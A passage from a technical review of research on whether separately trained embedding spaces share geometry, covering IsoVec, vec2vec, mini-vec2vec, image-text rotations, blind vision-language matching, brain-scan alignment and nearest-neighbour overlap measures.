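Marchisio and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction. Their method, IsoVec, makes isomorphism part of the training objective. They first train an English space and then hold it fixed. A second language learns from its own text while a penalty pushes its space towards the English geometry:

loss = (1 − β) × skip-gram loss + β × isomorphism loss

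The weight β controls the strength of the penalty. In one version, the penalty is the distance that remains between known translations after the best orthogonal map. Another uses 1 minus relational similarity. Two others need no dictionary. One sorts the cosines among the 2,000 most frequent words in each language and correlates the sorted lists. The other compares eigenvalues.

The IsoVec paper tested its method on Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil, each with 8 to 15 million words of news text. The table compares ordinary training with the penalty on relational similarity. Accuracy is the percentage of words whose first translation is correct.

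| Language | Relational similarity, ordinary | Relational similarity, IsoVec | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, IsoVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.32 | 0.54 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Ukrainian | 0.26 | 0.53 | 14.4 | 15.9 |
| Tamil | 0.27 | 0.47 | 11.6 | 10.3 |

The penalty raised relational similarity by at least 0.2 in every language but barely changed translation accuracy, which fell for Tamil. A different version, which started the known words at the positions of their English translations, gave the best overall accuracy at 16.9, 17.1 and 11.8. Within each language, runs with higher relational similarity did not have higher translation accuracy. The correlation between the two was −0.03 for Bengali and −0.54 for both Ukrainian and Tamil.

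Cserháti and Berend found a stronger correlation, about 0.9, between relational similarity and accuracy among maps that were at least 60% accurate. Accuracy for the IsoVec spaces was always far below 60%. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that the measures can detect large differences between pairs of spaces but may miss small ones, or differences among pairs that all match badly. This is a reason to be cautious about small changes in isomorphism scores for low-resource languages, including those in the 2020 experiments.

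IsoVec helped most when the two spaces were trained under different conditions. When the English vectors came from a different skip-gram program and a general web crawl, mapping ordinary vectors without a dictionary produced no correct translations in any of the three languages. Training with the sorted-cosine penalty raised accuracy to 13.5% for Bengali, 13.1% for Ukrainian and 6.8% for Tamil.

Another result contradicts a simple version of the scarcity explanation. Marchisio and colleagues increased the English news text almost a hundredfold while leaving the other languages' text unchanged. Accuracy with a dictionary improved by about two points in each language, but accuracy without one fell from 11.9% to 5.9% for Bengali and from 4.4% to zero for Ukrainian. The English space was better in itself, but it had apparently become too different from the other languages' spaces for the method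 to match them without a dictionary.

The experiments suggest that the skip-gram objective allows more than one geometry, since a modest penalty can change the result considerably. They do not show that the new geometry works equally well for its own language, because the researchers evaluated translation, not performance within Bengali, Ukrainian or Tamil. IsoVec also does not show that spaces converge by themselves, since the English space guides the second language throughout training.

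### Groups of related words, and newer models

A single similarity score for a whole embedding space can hide whether languages differ more within semantic domains or between them. In 2023 Lewis and colleagues compared word vectors from Wikipedias in 35 languages and found that relations among words varied less across languages within a domain, such as food or family, than between domains. For example, the relation between *uncle* and *aunt* is fairly similar across languages, but the relation between kinship words and words about property varies more. They also examined English essays by native speakers of these languages, which suggests a way to study such differences when everyone writes in the same language.

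This pattern would fit a claim about neighbourhoods better than one about whole geometries. It also helps explain how translation can succeed at a relational similarity of 0.65. To translate *uncle*, a map has to place it closer to the right word than to other kinship words, so the two embedding spaces must agree within that domain but need to match only roughly elsewhere.

The controlled comparison of Spanish and Basque used static word vectors, which give a word the same embedding in every sentence. A language model gives *bank* different embeddings in sentences about rivers and about money, and it usually learns from far more text. The 2020 results therefore do not show whether the remaining Basque gap would shrink or persist between two language models, one trained only on Basque and the other only on English. Repeating the comparison fairly with language models would require the same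 controls for the amount and content of the text, along with a pair of models trained on separate samples of one language.

Multilingual models do not test whether independently trained spaces become isomorphic, because they process all their languages with one set of weights and often share word fragments, such as names and numerals, among them. Training can therefore put translations close together without two spaces forming independently. The jointly trained vectors of 2019 have the same drawback. Wickramasinghe and de Silva (2025) found that traditional mapped embeddings usually gave worse results than methods that drew on multilingual models. Combining the two kinds of embedding worked best in most cases, though multilingual embeddings alone were sometimes better, especially for languages with little text. These results show that sharing information across languages during training is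 useful in practice, but they leave open how far separate monolingual models would converge without it.

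## Translating between embedding spaces without paired examples

MUSE and VecMap match words between two languages without a dictionary, using only the shapes of the languages' embedding spaces. Since 2025, researchers have tried the same thing with whole passages of text, images and their descriptions, and recordings of brain activity.

### Why matching without pairs is a stricter test

A rotation in 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, has 294,528 free parameters, but 768 linearly independent pairs of examples are enough to determine all of them if a rotation between the two spaces exists. Without pairs, the researcher must also work out which points correspond, and even 20 points in each space can be matched in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

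A flexible map can move one unlabelled cloud of points onto another, whatever the points represent, but it will then send most individual items to the wrong places. Researchers can detect these errors by testing the map on true pairs they kept out of training, so flexibility alone cannot produce high accuracy on that test.

Failing to find a map is much less informative. MUSE found almost no correct Finnish translations, even though a partly successful map existed. Symmetry can also make the right map impossible to find. If a cloud of points has the same bell-shaped spread in every direction, you can't tell from separate samples how it has been rotated.

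The test is even harder if the two models have embedded different texts. When they have embedded the same texts, every point in one cloud has a partner in the other, and the task is to match the pairs. With different texts, the points have no partners, and the researcher needs a map that works for texts in neither sample.

### Stitching and relative representations

Earlier methods relied on known correspondences. In model stitching, researchers feed the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another through a simple connecting layer, which they train on labelled examples. If the combined network performs well, the connecting layer must have translated most of what the second network needs. Bansal and colleagues, who described the Anna Karenina scenario, used this method in 2021. According to *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), such work showed that a linear connecting layer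 is often enough.

Moschella and colleagues introduced relative representations in 2022. They choose a set of items, called anchors, that both models have embedded, and describe every other item by its cosine similarity to each anchor. If *dog* and *car* are the anchors in the earlier three-word example, the relative representation of *cat* is (0.8, 0.6). Rotating the space by 90 degrees changes the coordinates of *cat* to (−0.6, 0.8) but doesn't change its relative representation. With enough varied anchors, two rotated copies of a space can be compared directly without fitting a map, but the anchors are themselves paired examples.

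### How vec2vec works

Jha and colleagues built a translator called vec2vec that needs no anchors. It has an input adapter and an output adapter for each embedding space, and a central network that both spaces share. The input adapters are small networks that map embeddings from either model into a common latent space. To translate from model A to model B, vec2vec applies A's input adapter, the central network and then B's output adapter. Ending with A's output adapter instead reconstructs the original vector.

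Training combines four losses:

- **Adversarial:** discriminators like the one in MUSE push the translator to make translated embeddings indistinguishable from real ones, and latent vectors from A indistinguishable from those from B.
- **Reconstruction:** an embedding that passes through the latent space and back to its own space should return to where it began.
- **Cycle consistency:** an embedding that goes from A to B and back to A should also return to where it began.
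- **Distance preservation:** the dot products among translated embeddings should match those among the originals.

Without the distance-preservation loss, a translator could do well on the other three losses and still be wrong. Suppose it sends texts about dogs to the region where model B puts texts about cars, and texts about cars to the region for dogs. If the two regions have similar shapes, the discriminators will not detect the swap, and translating back will undo it. But the swap changes how similar these texts are to all the others, including texts about cats, and the distance-preservation loss penalises that change. The method therefore assumes that the two spaces have similar geometry, and its success tests that assumption.

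### Results on text

Jha and colleagues took their texts from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They trained each translator on two disjoint sets of 1 million text sequences, one for each model. They then translated the embeddings of 65,536 texts in batches of 8,192 and measured top-1 accuracy, the share of translated vectors whose nearest neighbor among the other model's embeddings was the embedding of the same text.

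With five text encoders, there were 20 directions of translation. The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its target ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across these directions. The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 0.96, but the highest value in its main table is 0.92. Top-1 accuracy was above 0.9 in 18 of the 20 directions.

| Translation | Cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy with no translation |
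|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| GTR to GTE | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Stella to GTE | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E5 to GTE | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column shows that some of these successes required no translator. GTE, Stella and E5 are all built on BERT, and their untranslated embeddings match with at least 0.99 accuracy. Networks that began from separate random weights would have unrelated axes, so these three probably inherited theirs from the same pretrained model. They therefore don't count as the separate training runs that the hypothesis requires.

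The other 14 directions are better evidence, because GTR is built on a different model, T5, and Granite on RoBERTa. Untranslated embeddings matched at chance level. With vec2vec, accuracy was above 0.9 in 12 directions and above 0.8 in the other two. Jha and colleagues also translated between GTE and Qwen, an encoder 37 times the size of GTE. Accuracy was 0.92 in one direction and 0.88 in the other, though among only 1,024 candidates.

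### Where vec2vec fails

Training is unreliable for unrelated models. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators from different random starts for a related pair of encoders and another 15 for an unrelated pair. Within a fixed amount of training, 14 translators for the related pair reached 80% accuracy, but only 3 for the unrelated pair did. The main results use the best of several starts. If researchers choose the best run by its accuracy on known pairs, the method uses a small amount of paired information.

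For GTE to GTR, accuracy fell from 0.91 to zero when Jha and colleagues did not tune the settings, and also when they removed the distance-preservation loss, the cycle loss or the latent-space discriminator. They conclude that every component is critical. But the test of random starts suggests that a training run has a one-in-five chance of success. If each reduced version was trained only once, all five would fail about a third of the time even if none of the changes mattered.

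The translator needs a lot of embeddings. With 1 million GTR embeddings but only 10,000 from GTE, accuracy was 0.01. It rose to 0.81 with 50,000 GTE embeddings and 0.92 with 500,000, but did not improve further with 1 million.

Translators trained on Natural Questions worked well on tweets in most directions, but much less well on medical records, where accuracy between encoders with different backbones ranged from 0.01 to 0.60. A single rotation should hold for any text, so this drop appears to be evidence against one, but it does not show that the spaces themselves stop corresponding. Part of the drop occurs because medical records are harder to tell apart. Untranslated Stella and E5 embeddings, for instance, matched 99% of the time on Natural Questions and only 59% on the records. The translator also adds errors, as a nonlinear network easily can on unfamiliar inputs. On the records, untranslated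 GTE embeddings matched their E5 counterparts 98% of the time, but translating them first reduced this to 54%.

Results with CLIP's text encoder, which learned from images and captions together, were the most uneven.

| Text encoder | Accuracy translating into CLIP | Accuracy translating from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Stella | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| GTR | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| E5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
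| GTE | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros for GTE probably come more from the training than from the geometry. GTE and Stella embeddings match perfectly on these texts, and Stella reaches 0.61 with CLIP, so GTE's space cannot be hopelessly different from CLIP's.

Jha and colleagues also translated Granite's caption embeddings into CLIP's space and used them to search CLIP's image embeddings. The right image was among the top 16 of 5,000 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption embeddings and 0.3% by chance. Granite's training included no images, but CLIP's training had already aligned captions with images.

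### A linear method: mini-vec2vec

The translator in vec2vec is nonlinear, but Dar showed that a linear map can do the same work. His method, mini-vec2vec, has six steps:

1. Subtract the average vector from each space and scale every embedding to length 1.
2. Group the embeddings in each space into 20 clusters, and calculate the cosines among the cluster centres.
3. Match the two sets of centres so that their tables of cosines agree as closely as possible.
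4. Describe every text by its cosines with the matched centres, which act as anchors. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to get 30 sets of clusters, and join the results into a list of 600 numbers for each text.
5. Pair each text from the first space with the average of the 50 texts from the second whose lists are most similar, and fit an orthogonal map to these artificial pairs.
6. Apply the map, find each text's 50 nearest neighbours in the second space, fit a new map to them, and average it with the old one. After 50 to 100 rounds, make a final correction with 500 clusters.

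Matching the centres in step 3 is a quadratic assignment problem. The score for a matching is the sum, over all pairs of centres, of the cosine in one space times the cosine of the matched pair in the other. Suppose there are three clusters, about dogs, cats and cars, with cosines of 0.8 (dogs and cats), 0.6 (cats and cars) and 0 (dogs and cars) in both spaces. The correct matching scores 0.8² + 0.6² + 0² = 1. Swapping dogs and cars scores 0.96, and the other four matchings score between 0.36 and 0.64. The correct matching scores highest, but a little noise could put the swap ahead. Dar therefore repeats the matching 30 times with fresh clusters to reduce the influence of the occasional wrong match.

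Dar ran mini-vec2vec on the five main encoders from the vec2vec experiments, using 60,000 texts from Natural Questions, with 8,192 of them held out for testing. Accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 in all 20 directions and varied little across three runs. Each run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU. The one difficult pair, GTR and GTE, needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and even its failed runs were about 90% accurate.

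These results strengthen the case for a shared geometry in two ways. First, the method uses a linear map that starts as a rotation and stays close to one, which has far less freedom than a neural network to bend one space into the shape of another. (The final map is not exactly orthogonal because the method averages successive rotations.) Second, the method's reliability suggests that vec2vec's instability came from adversarial training rather than from differences between the spaces.

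Removing the need for paired examples also makes translation easy enough to threaten the privacy of stored embeddings. Jha and colleagues warn that anyone who obtains the embeddings may be able to extract sensitive information about the original texts without access to the model that produced them.

### Near-perfect retrieval, large errors

The embeddings of all texts tend to point in roughly the same direction, so an average cosine of 0.8 or 0.9 is weaker evidence of isomorphism than it sounds. Suppose a translator ignored its input and always returned the direction of the average embedding. If the embeddings have length 1, its mean cosine with the right answers would equal the length of the average embedding. According to Dar, that average accounts for roughly 30% to 70% of the length of these embeddings, so this translator could score as much as 0.7.

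Cosine similarity can be misleading, as one baseline in the vec2vec experiments shows. The baseline used optimal transport, a method that finds the best overall pairing between two clouds of points, to match Granite and GTE embeddings of the same texts. It reached a cosine of 0.85 but a top-1 accuracy of zero, while vec2vec reached a cosine of 0.87 and an accuracy of 0.95 for the same two models.

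Dar measured cosines between 0.49 and 0.71 after subtracting the average vector. He warns that these values understate the similarity in the original spaces. But the hypothesis is about how items are arranged relative to one another, and the average vector doesn't affect that arrangement. For embeddings of length 1, a mean cosine of c corresponds to a relative error ‖XW − Y‖ / ‖Y‖ of √(2 − 2c).

| Mean cosine | Relative error |
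|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 0.49 | 1.01 |

A map that sent every item to the origin would have a relative error of 1. The worst of Dar's maps does no better, though shrinking its output would reduce its error to about 0.87. Maps fitted to known pairs might have lower errors, so these figures are upper limits on the mismatch.

Retrieval can be almost perfect despite errors of this size because the wrong candidates are usually even less similar to the translated vector than the right one is. If the 8,191 wrong candidates pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest would typically have a cosine of about 0.14 with the translated vector. Real texts are more alike than that, but a cosine of 0.5 with the right candidate is usually still the highest. High retrieval accuracy therefore shows that two spaces share enough structure to identify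 individual texts, which is a much weaker property than having the same distances.

### Shared training as an explanation

The vec2vec experiments trained each translator on two disjoint sets of a million texts, one for each encoder. But the encoders had already learned from large text collections, which may have overlapped. None of the experiments compared encoders trained on separate text, which would show how much any overlap contributes to the results.

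The encoders' training objectives are also similar; E5 and GTE, for example, were both trained contrastively. Huh and colleagues argue that two ideal contrastive learners given the same matching pairs would reproduce the same table of dot products. Similar pairs and a similar objective could therefore explain much of the agreement, whether or not models in general are converging. This limits what we can infer about the broader hypothesis from the results of Jha and colleagues, but it is not an objection to the conjecture they set out to test, which covers only networks with the same objective.

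Both sets of embeddings in each experiment also came from Natural Questions. MUSE failed when the embeddings for its two languages came from different kinds of text, and vec2vec might fail for the same reason if one set came from encyclopedia articles and the other from legal contracts.

These experiments also don't show that larger encoders or more training bring embedding spaces closer together. The five main encoders have between 109 and 278 million parameters, and neither study varied an encoder's size or training while holding the rest constant.

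### A rotation between image-text models

*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, by Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, tests directly for a rotation, but with paired examples. The researchers compared OpenAI's CLIP with three other models that each have an image encoder and a text encoder: a CLIP model trained on the public LAION-400M collection, SigLIP and FLAVA. For each comparison, they ran the same images through both models and used the Procrustes method to fit an orthogonal map between the embeddings. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, the map raised the cosine similarity between the two models' embeddings of an image from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9.

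They then applied the rotation to text, which they had not used to choose it, and the two models' embeddings of the same text also became much more similar. The rotation could have failed on text, because images and texts occupy largely separate regions of each model's space, and a map can fit one region well while distorting the other. Unrestricted linear maps and neural networks fitted the images better than the rotation did, but carried over poorly to text.

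Images from only 10 to 15 breeds were enough to fit the rotation, which then worked on the remaining breeds. A map fitted to pets also worked on a collection of everyday objects.

In the theory of prediction models, equal predictions guarantee only a linear map between embeddings. A proof by Gupta and colleagues helps narrow that map to a rotation or reflection. Suppose that two models agree on the similarity between every image and each of a varied set of reference texts. Roeder and colleagues' argument then gives a linear map A between the models' image embeddings. Because these models scale all their embeddings to length 1, A must preserve the length of every image's embedding. In two dimensions, three images are enough to force A to be a rotation or reflection, provided that no two of their embeddings lie on the same line through the origin. In 512 dimensions, it takes at least 131,328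 images, the number of free entries in a symmetric 512 × 512 matrix.

Models trained on different collections will agree on these similarities, up to a constant, if each collection is a filtered version of the same underlying set of image-text pairs. Images must be filtered without regard to their texts, and texts without regard to their images. Web collections break this condition if, for example, their makers discard images whose captions match them poorly.

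Part of the cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 comes from the second model's average embedding, a weakness shared by the vec2vec results. The researchers subtract each model's average embedding before rotating, then add the second model's average back. They mainly tested whether mapped items landed in the right class, and they do not claim that the map helps with finer-grained search.

### Matching images to language blindly

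Vision and language models trained separately are a harder case. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match their embeddings without any image-text pairs, using 33 vision models, 27 language models and four datasets. For each class, such as cats or aeroplanes, they averaged the vision model's embeddings of its images and the language model's embeddings of its descriptions, which gave one point per class in each space. They then looked for the matching between points that made the pairwise similarities in the two spaces agree best, the same kind of problem as matching cluster centres in mini-vec2vec.

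There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten classes, and a random choice gets one class right on average. Finding the best matching exactly quickly becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. Even Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, failed on problems with fewer than 30 classes. Schnaus and colleagues developed a solver that searches for good matchings and also calculates a lower limit on the mismatch of any matching. If the solver's best matching reaches this limit but is still wrong, the error comes from the geometry of the two spaces, not from the search.

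They found better-than-trivial matchings for many sets of classes, and used this approach to build an image classifier without any labelled images. But accuracy varied greatly with the choice of classes, and they say that success is not guaranteed for an arbitrary set. They therefore developed a way to select sets for which a match is very likely. High accuracy on selected sets shows that vision and language models share some structure, but it is weak evidence of how well they match on a typical set.

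Schnaus and colleagues started with correctly matched images and captions, then shuffled a growing share of the captions. The overlap between nearest neighbours fell steadily, which suggests that the correct matching stands out. The supplement to *It's a (Blind) Match!* notes that networks with random weights show a similar trend, so the trend alone is weak evidence that training aligns the two spaces. An untrained network can still give similar inputs similar outputs, so some agreement between images and captions exists before any learning. A fair test of convergence has to show how much training adds to that agreement.

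### Brain recordings from different people

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) applied the linear method to brain scans of eight volunteers who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times. For each person, the researchers trained an encoder to give similar embeddings to the scans from repeated viewings of the same photograph. They then used mini-vec2vec to find a rotation between the embeddings of each pair of people, excluding photographs that both had seen.

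The test used 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. After rotation, an embedding from one person's brain was closest to the other person's embedding of the same photograph 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. Combining all the pairwise rotations into one shared space raised this to 82%. Fitting the rotation with paired photographs gave 88%, so the unpaired method achieved most of what a rotation can. To choose among ten candidate rotations for each pair of people, the researchers checked that going from one person to another through a third gave the same result as going directly, which requires no paired photographs.

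The geometry matched less closely than one might expect from these figures. The correlation between two people's lists of pairwise distances averaged 0.63. Rotation cannot change this correlation, which was the same with and without paired training. Mapping the scans into a language model's space instead raised the correlation to 0.76 but lowered retrieval to 35%. Closer agreement on distances can therefore accompany worse retrieval. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues say that establishing even approximate isometry would require direct tests of distances.

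The researchers also point out that all eight encoders had the same design and objective, which may have contributed to the match. The volunteers' visual systems also share a common biology, so agreement among them is weaker evidence for convergence than agreement among unrelated systems would be. When they fitted maps from artificial networks to the brain embeddings, this time using paired images, the best rotation identified the right photograph 29% of the time and the best unrestricted linear map 51%. The networks' embeddings contain much of the information in the brain embeddings, but arrange it differently.

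The follow-ups to vec2vec have so far succeeded, but they are not fully independent replications. Dar reused the same encoders and text collection, and Jha co-wrote both vec2vec and the brain study.

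## Separately trained image and language models

Two text encoders may agree because they learned from similar text with similar objectives. A vision model trained only on photographs and a language model trained only on text have less in common, so a match between them would be stronger evidence for the hypothesis. To test for a match, researchers run a set of images through the vision model and their captions through the language model. They then check whether images with similar embeddings have captions with similar embeddings.

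### Three measures of similarity

Much of the disagreement over the results comes from the choice of measure.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap considers only which items are close to which. For item i, let A(i) be the k items whose images are nearest to its image, and B(i) the k items whose captions are nearest to its caption. The item's score is

|A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

and the overlap is the average score over all items. Suppose k is 3 and the item is a photograph of a dog on a beach. The vision model's nearest images show a child on a beach, a horse on a beach and a dog in the snow. The language model's nearest captions describe the same child on a beach, a dog on a sofa and a dog in a kennel. The two sets share one item out of three, so the score is 0.33. If two other items score 0.67 and 0, the average for the three is also 0.33.

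Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of items in each space and correlates the two lists. It closely resembles the relational similarity that Vulić and colleagues calculated for word vectors. Researchers often correlate ranks instead of raw distances, so that every pair counts equally, including pairs of unrelated items.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of dot products. After subtracting the average embedding from each space, let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of items i and j in one space and Lᵢⱼ their dot product in the other. Then

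CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs. CKA is 1 if an orthogonal map and an overall change of scale relate the two centred spaces. Large entries contribute most to the sums, so the score depends mainly on the directions in which the items vary most.

Moving *cat* in the earlier example of *dog*, *cat* and *car* shows how the measures differ.

| Change to the second space | Overlap, k = 1 | RSA (ranks) | CKA |
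|---|---|---|---|
| *Cat* moved towards *dog* | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| *Cat* moved towards *car* | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The second change gives *cat* a new nearest neighbour and reverses the order of two distances, which lowers the overlap and RSA. CKA is nearly the same in the two cases because they share the largest contrast, between *dog* and *car*.

### The 2024 experiment

The claim that vision and language models are converging comes largely from an experiment by Huh and colleagues. They took 1,024 captioned images from WIT, a collection drawn from Wikipedia, and measured overlap with k = 10. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, as well as image classifiers, masked autoencoders and CLIP. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every layer of one with every layer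 of the other and kept the highest score.

Language models that were better at predicting ordinary web text overlapped more with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Larger and more capable vision models also overlapped more with the language models. CLIP had the highest overlap scores, as expected for a model trained on captions, but its scores fell after further training to classify images.

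The highest score, 0.16, means that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one space were also among its ten nearest in the other, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. The experiment therefore found a clear trend, but the spaces were still far from isomorphic.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, but it showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They argued that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter exactly how similar two very different things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they restricted CKA to nearby items, the trend became clearer as the neighbourhoods shrank.

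They also tested whether short captions lowered the scores. They had a language model summarize very detailed image descriptions at different lengths. Longer captions gave higher overlap, which fits their view that the information shared by the two inputs limits agreement.

### Rotating pictures onto words

In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) tested directly for a map between the spaces, which an overlap score does not require, using 14 vision models and 14 language models. They represented each concept in a vision model by the average embedding of its photographs, and in a language model by the average embedding of its name in Wikipedia sentences. If one space had more dimensions than the other, they kept only its main directions of variation. They then fitted an orthogonal map to 70% of the concepts and used it to look up names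 for the rest among 79,059 candidates.

The best pair of models was the image classifier ResNet152 and the language model OPT-30B. With this pair, a correct name was among the nearest 100 words for 64.1% of concepts, compared with 0.15% for random guessing. Li and colleagues also mapped a shuffled copy of OPT-30B's space onto the original, to check that a rotation could not fit unrelated spaces this well, and the score was 0.11%. Larger language models did better, with no sign of levelling off, while larger vision models improved the score only slightly.

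ResNet152 was trained to sort photographs into categories named by people, which may have made the structure of its embedding space more like that of language. The masked autoencoders were trained without labels, and Li and colleagues regard these models' results as the strongest evidence. When paired with OPT-30B, the largest autoencoder still placed a correct name among the nearest 100 words for about 56% of concepts.

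The match was usually coarse. Even with the best pair of models, the nearest word was correct for only about one concept in twenty. When the researchers mapped the largest masked autoencoder's embeddings of carabiner photographs into the language space, the nearest words were *clamp*, *wrench*, *screwdriver* and *socket wrench*, with *carabiner* fifth. Li and colleagues say that a neighbourhood of 100 words corresponds roughly to a broad semantic class.

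Words with several meanings were much harder to match. For ResNet152 and OPT-30B, the success rate was 57.2% for words with one meaning and 25.4% for words with four or more. As with Spanish *dedo*, a single vector that averages an ambiguous word's meanings cannot match the separate pictures the word may refer to. Common names were also harder to match than rare ones. The success rate was 24.7% for names among the 10,000 most frequent and 64.0% for those outside the top 100,000.

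A map fitted only to nouns also worked for verbs and adjectives. Li and colleagues tested it on these words with a smaller list of 1,690 candidates, and the map between ResNet152 and OPT-30B reached 61.2% for verbs and 57.3% for adjectives, compared with less than 8% by chance. They could not find a map without paired examples, although Schnaus and colleagues later matched some small sets of classes without them.

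These results show that a rotation captures much of the relation between concepts, but not whether two models arrange individual pictures and sentences alike. This is because averaging hundreds of photographs before the comparison removes differences in pose, lighting and background.

### Larger collections

Koepke and colleagues tested individual images and captions, using the protocol of the 2024 experiment but many more items. Increasing the number of items from 1,024 to a million made much closer neighbours available. The average cosine between an image and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2, and the average for captions rose from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA.

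The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours of each item in DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA (k = 10) fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour (k = 1), it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, or from about one item in 17 to one in 1,000. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers' filters had missed.

The overlap between models of the same modality changed much less as the collection grew. With k = 1, it stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. These pairs favor high overlap, because the models in each share a design and training method. The overlap was lower between DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which do not. But no same-modality pair lost more than about half its overlap, whereas the overlap between vision and language models fell roughly fiftyfold.

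The researchers tried several other explanations for the drop. They chose the best layers afresh for each size of collection, replaced both models with larger ones, and tried vision and language models from other families. The overlap still fell. They also had Gemini, a multimodal model from Google, write new captions of about 500 words for a million images. The new captions raised the scores but did not prevent the decline. Smaller experiments with video and audio gave a similar pattern. (Overlap was stable if k grew with the collection, at 1% of its size, but researchers dispute what such large neighbourhoods show.)

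### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend from 2024 continued. They fitted a line relating benchmark scores to overlap for 19 of the language models that Huh and colleagues used, then checked how well it predicted the overlap of 36 newer models.

R², the measure of success, is 1 if the line predicts perfectly, 0 if it does no better than always guessing the new models' average, and negative if it does worse. The table gives averages over four sizes of DINOv2.

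| Benchmark | Overlap, 19 original models | Overlap, recent models | RSA, recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.26 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.63 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −0.62 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −1.11 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −1.43 |

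For overlap, the old line still has some predictive value on the first two benchmarks but fails on the other four. For RSA, it fails on all six. Koepke and colleagues put less weight on the first two benchmarks because recent models score near the maximum on them. The line also fails for recent models that had only their initial training, so later training to follow instructions or reason cannot fully explain the failure.

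Agreement can still be rising when R² is negative. Suppose the old line predicts overlaps of 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19 for three new models, but the true values are 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16. The true values rise exactly as fast as predicted, so they correlate perfectly with the predictions. But each prediction is 0.03 too high, so R² is 1 − 0.0027/0.0002 = −12.5.

The curves that the researchers fitted without assuming a straight line are better evidence for a plateau. For both RSA and CKA, these curves flatten over the range of the recent models on every benchmark. But CKA had shown little trend among the original models, so its flat curve is little help in judging whether an earlier trend has ended.

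### Many captions for one picture

The overlap measure assumes that images and captions match one to one. But a picture of a harbour could have thousands of accurate captions, and the caption "a boat in a harbour" fits many pictures.

Having several pictures for each caption can lower the overlap between the image and language models' nearest neighbours, even if neither model has changed. Suppose each caption in a collection comes with 12 pictures. In the image model, the nearest neighbours of a harbour picture will probably be other pictures made for the same caption. In the language model, those pictures all share one vector, so after the repeated copies are removed, the nearest neighbours are captions about other scenes, and the measure counts this difference as disagreement.

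Koepke and colleagues measured the effect using a dataset with up to 12 generated images per caption and up to 11 generated captions per image.

| What they added | Overlap, k = 10 | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| More images per caption | 0.119 to 0.012 | stayed within 0.56–0.59 | stayed within 0.63–0.66 |
| More captions per image | 0.110 to 0.008 | stayed within 0.37–0.40 | stayed within 0.47–0.50 |

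Overlap fell by about 90%, but the two measures based on all pairs hardly changed. Koepke and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in overlap to the protocol rather than to a real loss of agreement. Overlap also fell on natural examples from WIT, where about a quarter of the images had more than one caption before the researchers removed duplicates.

They instead interpret the drop in larger collections as a sign that the models organise fine detail differently, and they cite the stable same-modality pairs as support. But two vision models receive the same image, and two language models the same caption, so the many-to-many problem doesn't arise for those pairs. A collection of 15 million will contain many pictures that fit a given caption almost equally well, even without exact duplicates, so some of the decline could have the same cause as the drop in the table. The 500-word captions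 are a better control because a long description fits fewer pictures, and the overlap still fell with them.

Another way to deal with the problem is to average several captions of each image. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, fitted linear maps between the spaces and measured how well one model's embeddings predicted the other's. The prediction improved as they averaged more captions per image, up to about ten, and more generated images per caption, up to about seven. Averaging didn't help when they shuffled the pairs, so the improvement depended on the captions matching the images. In *Dynamic Reflections* (2025), using all ten available captions for each video also gave much higher scores.

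Averaging removes details specific to one caption, such as the order in which its author mentioned things. The improvement suggests that a low score for a single caption is partly due to the caption rather than the models. But He and colleagues tested whether a linear map can predict one space from the other, which is a weaker requirement than matching distances.

They also found that the alignment depends on meaning. Turning the images grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did little or no harm, but removing either the objects or the background lowered the scores. Scrambling the words of a caption made it much harder to predict the language embedding from the image. Word order would not matter if the match were based only on which objects are present, so the shared structure seems to include more than that.

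### How close the two modalities come

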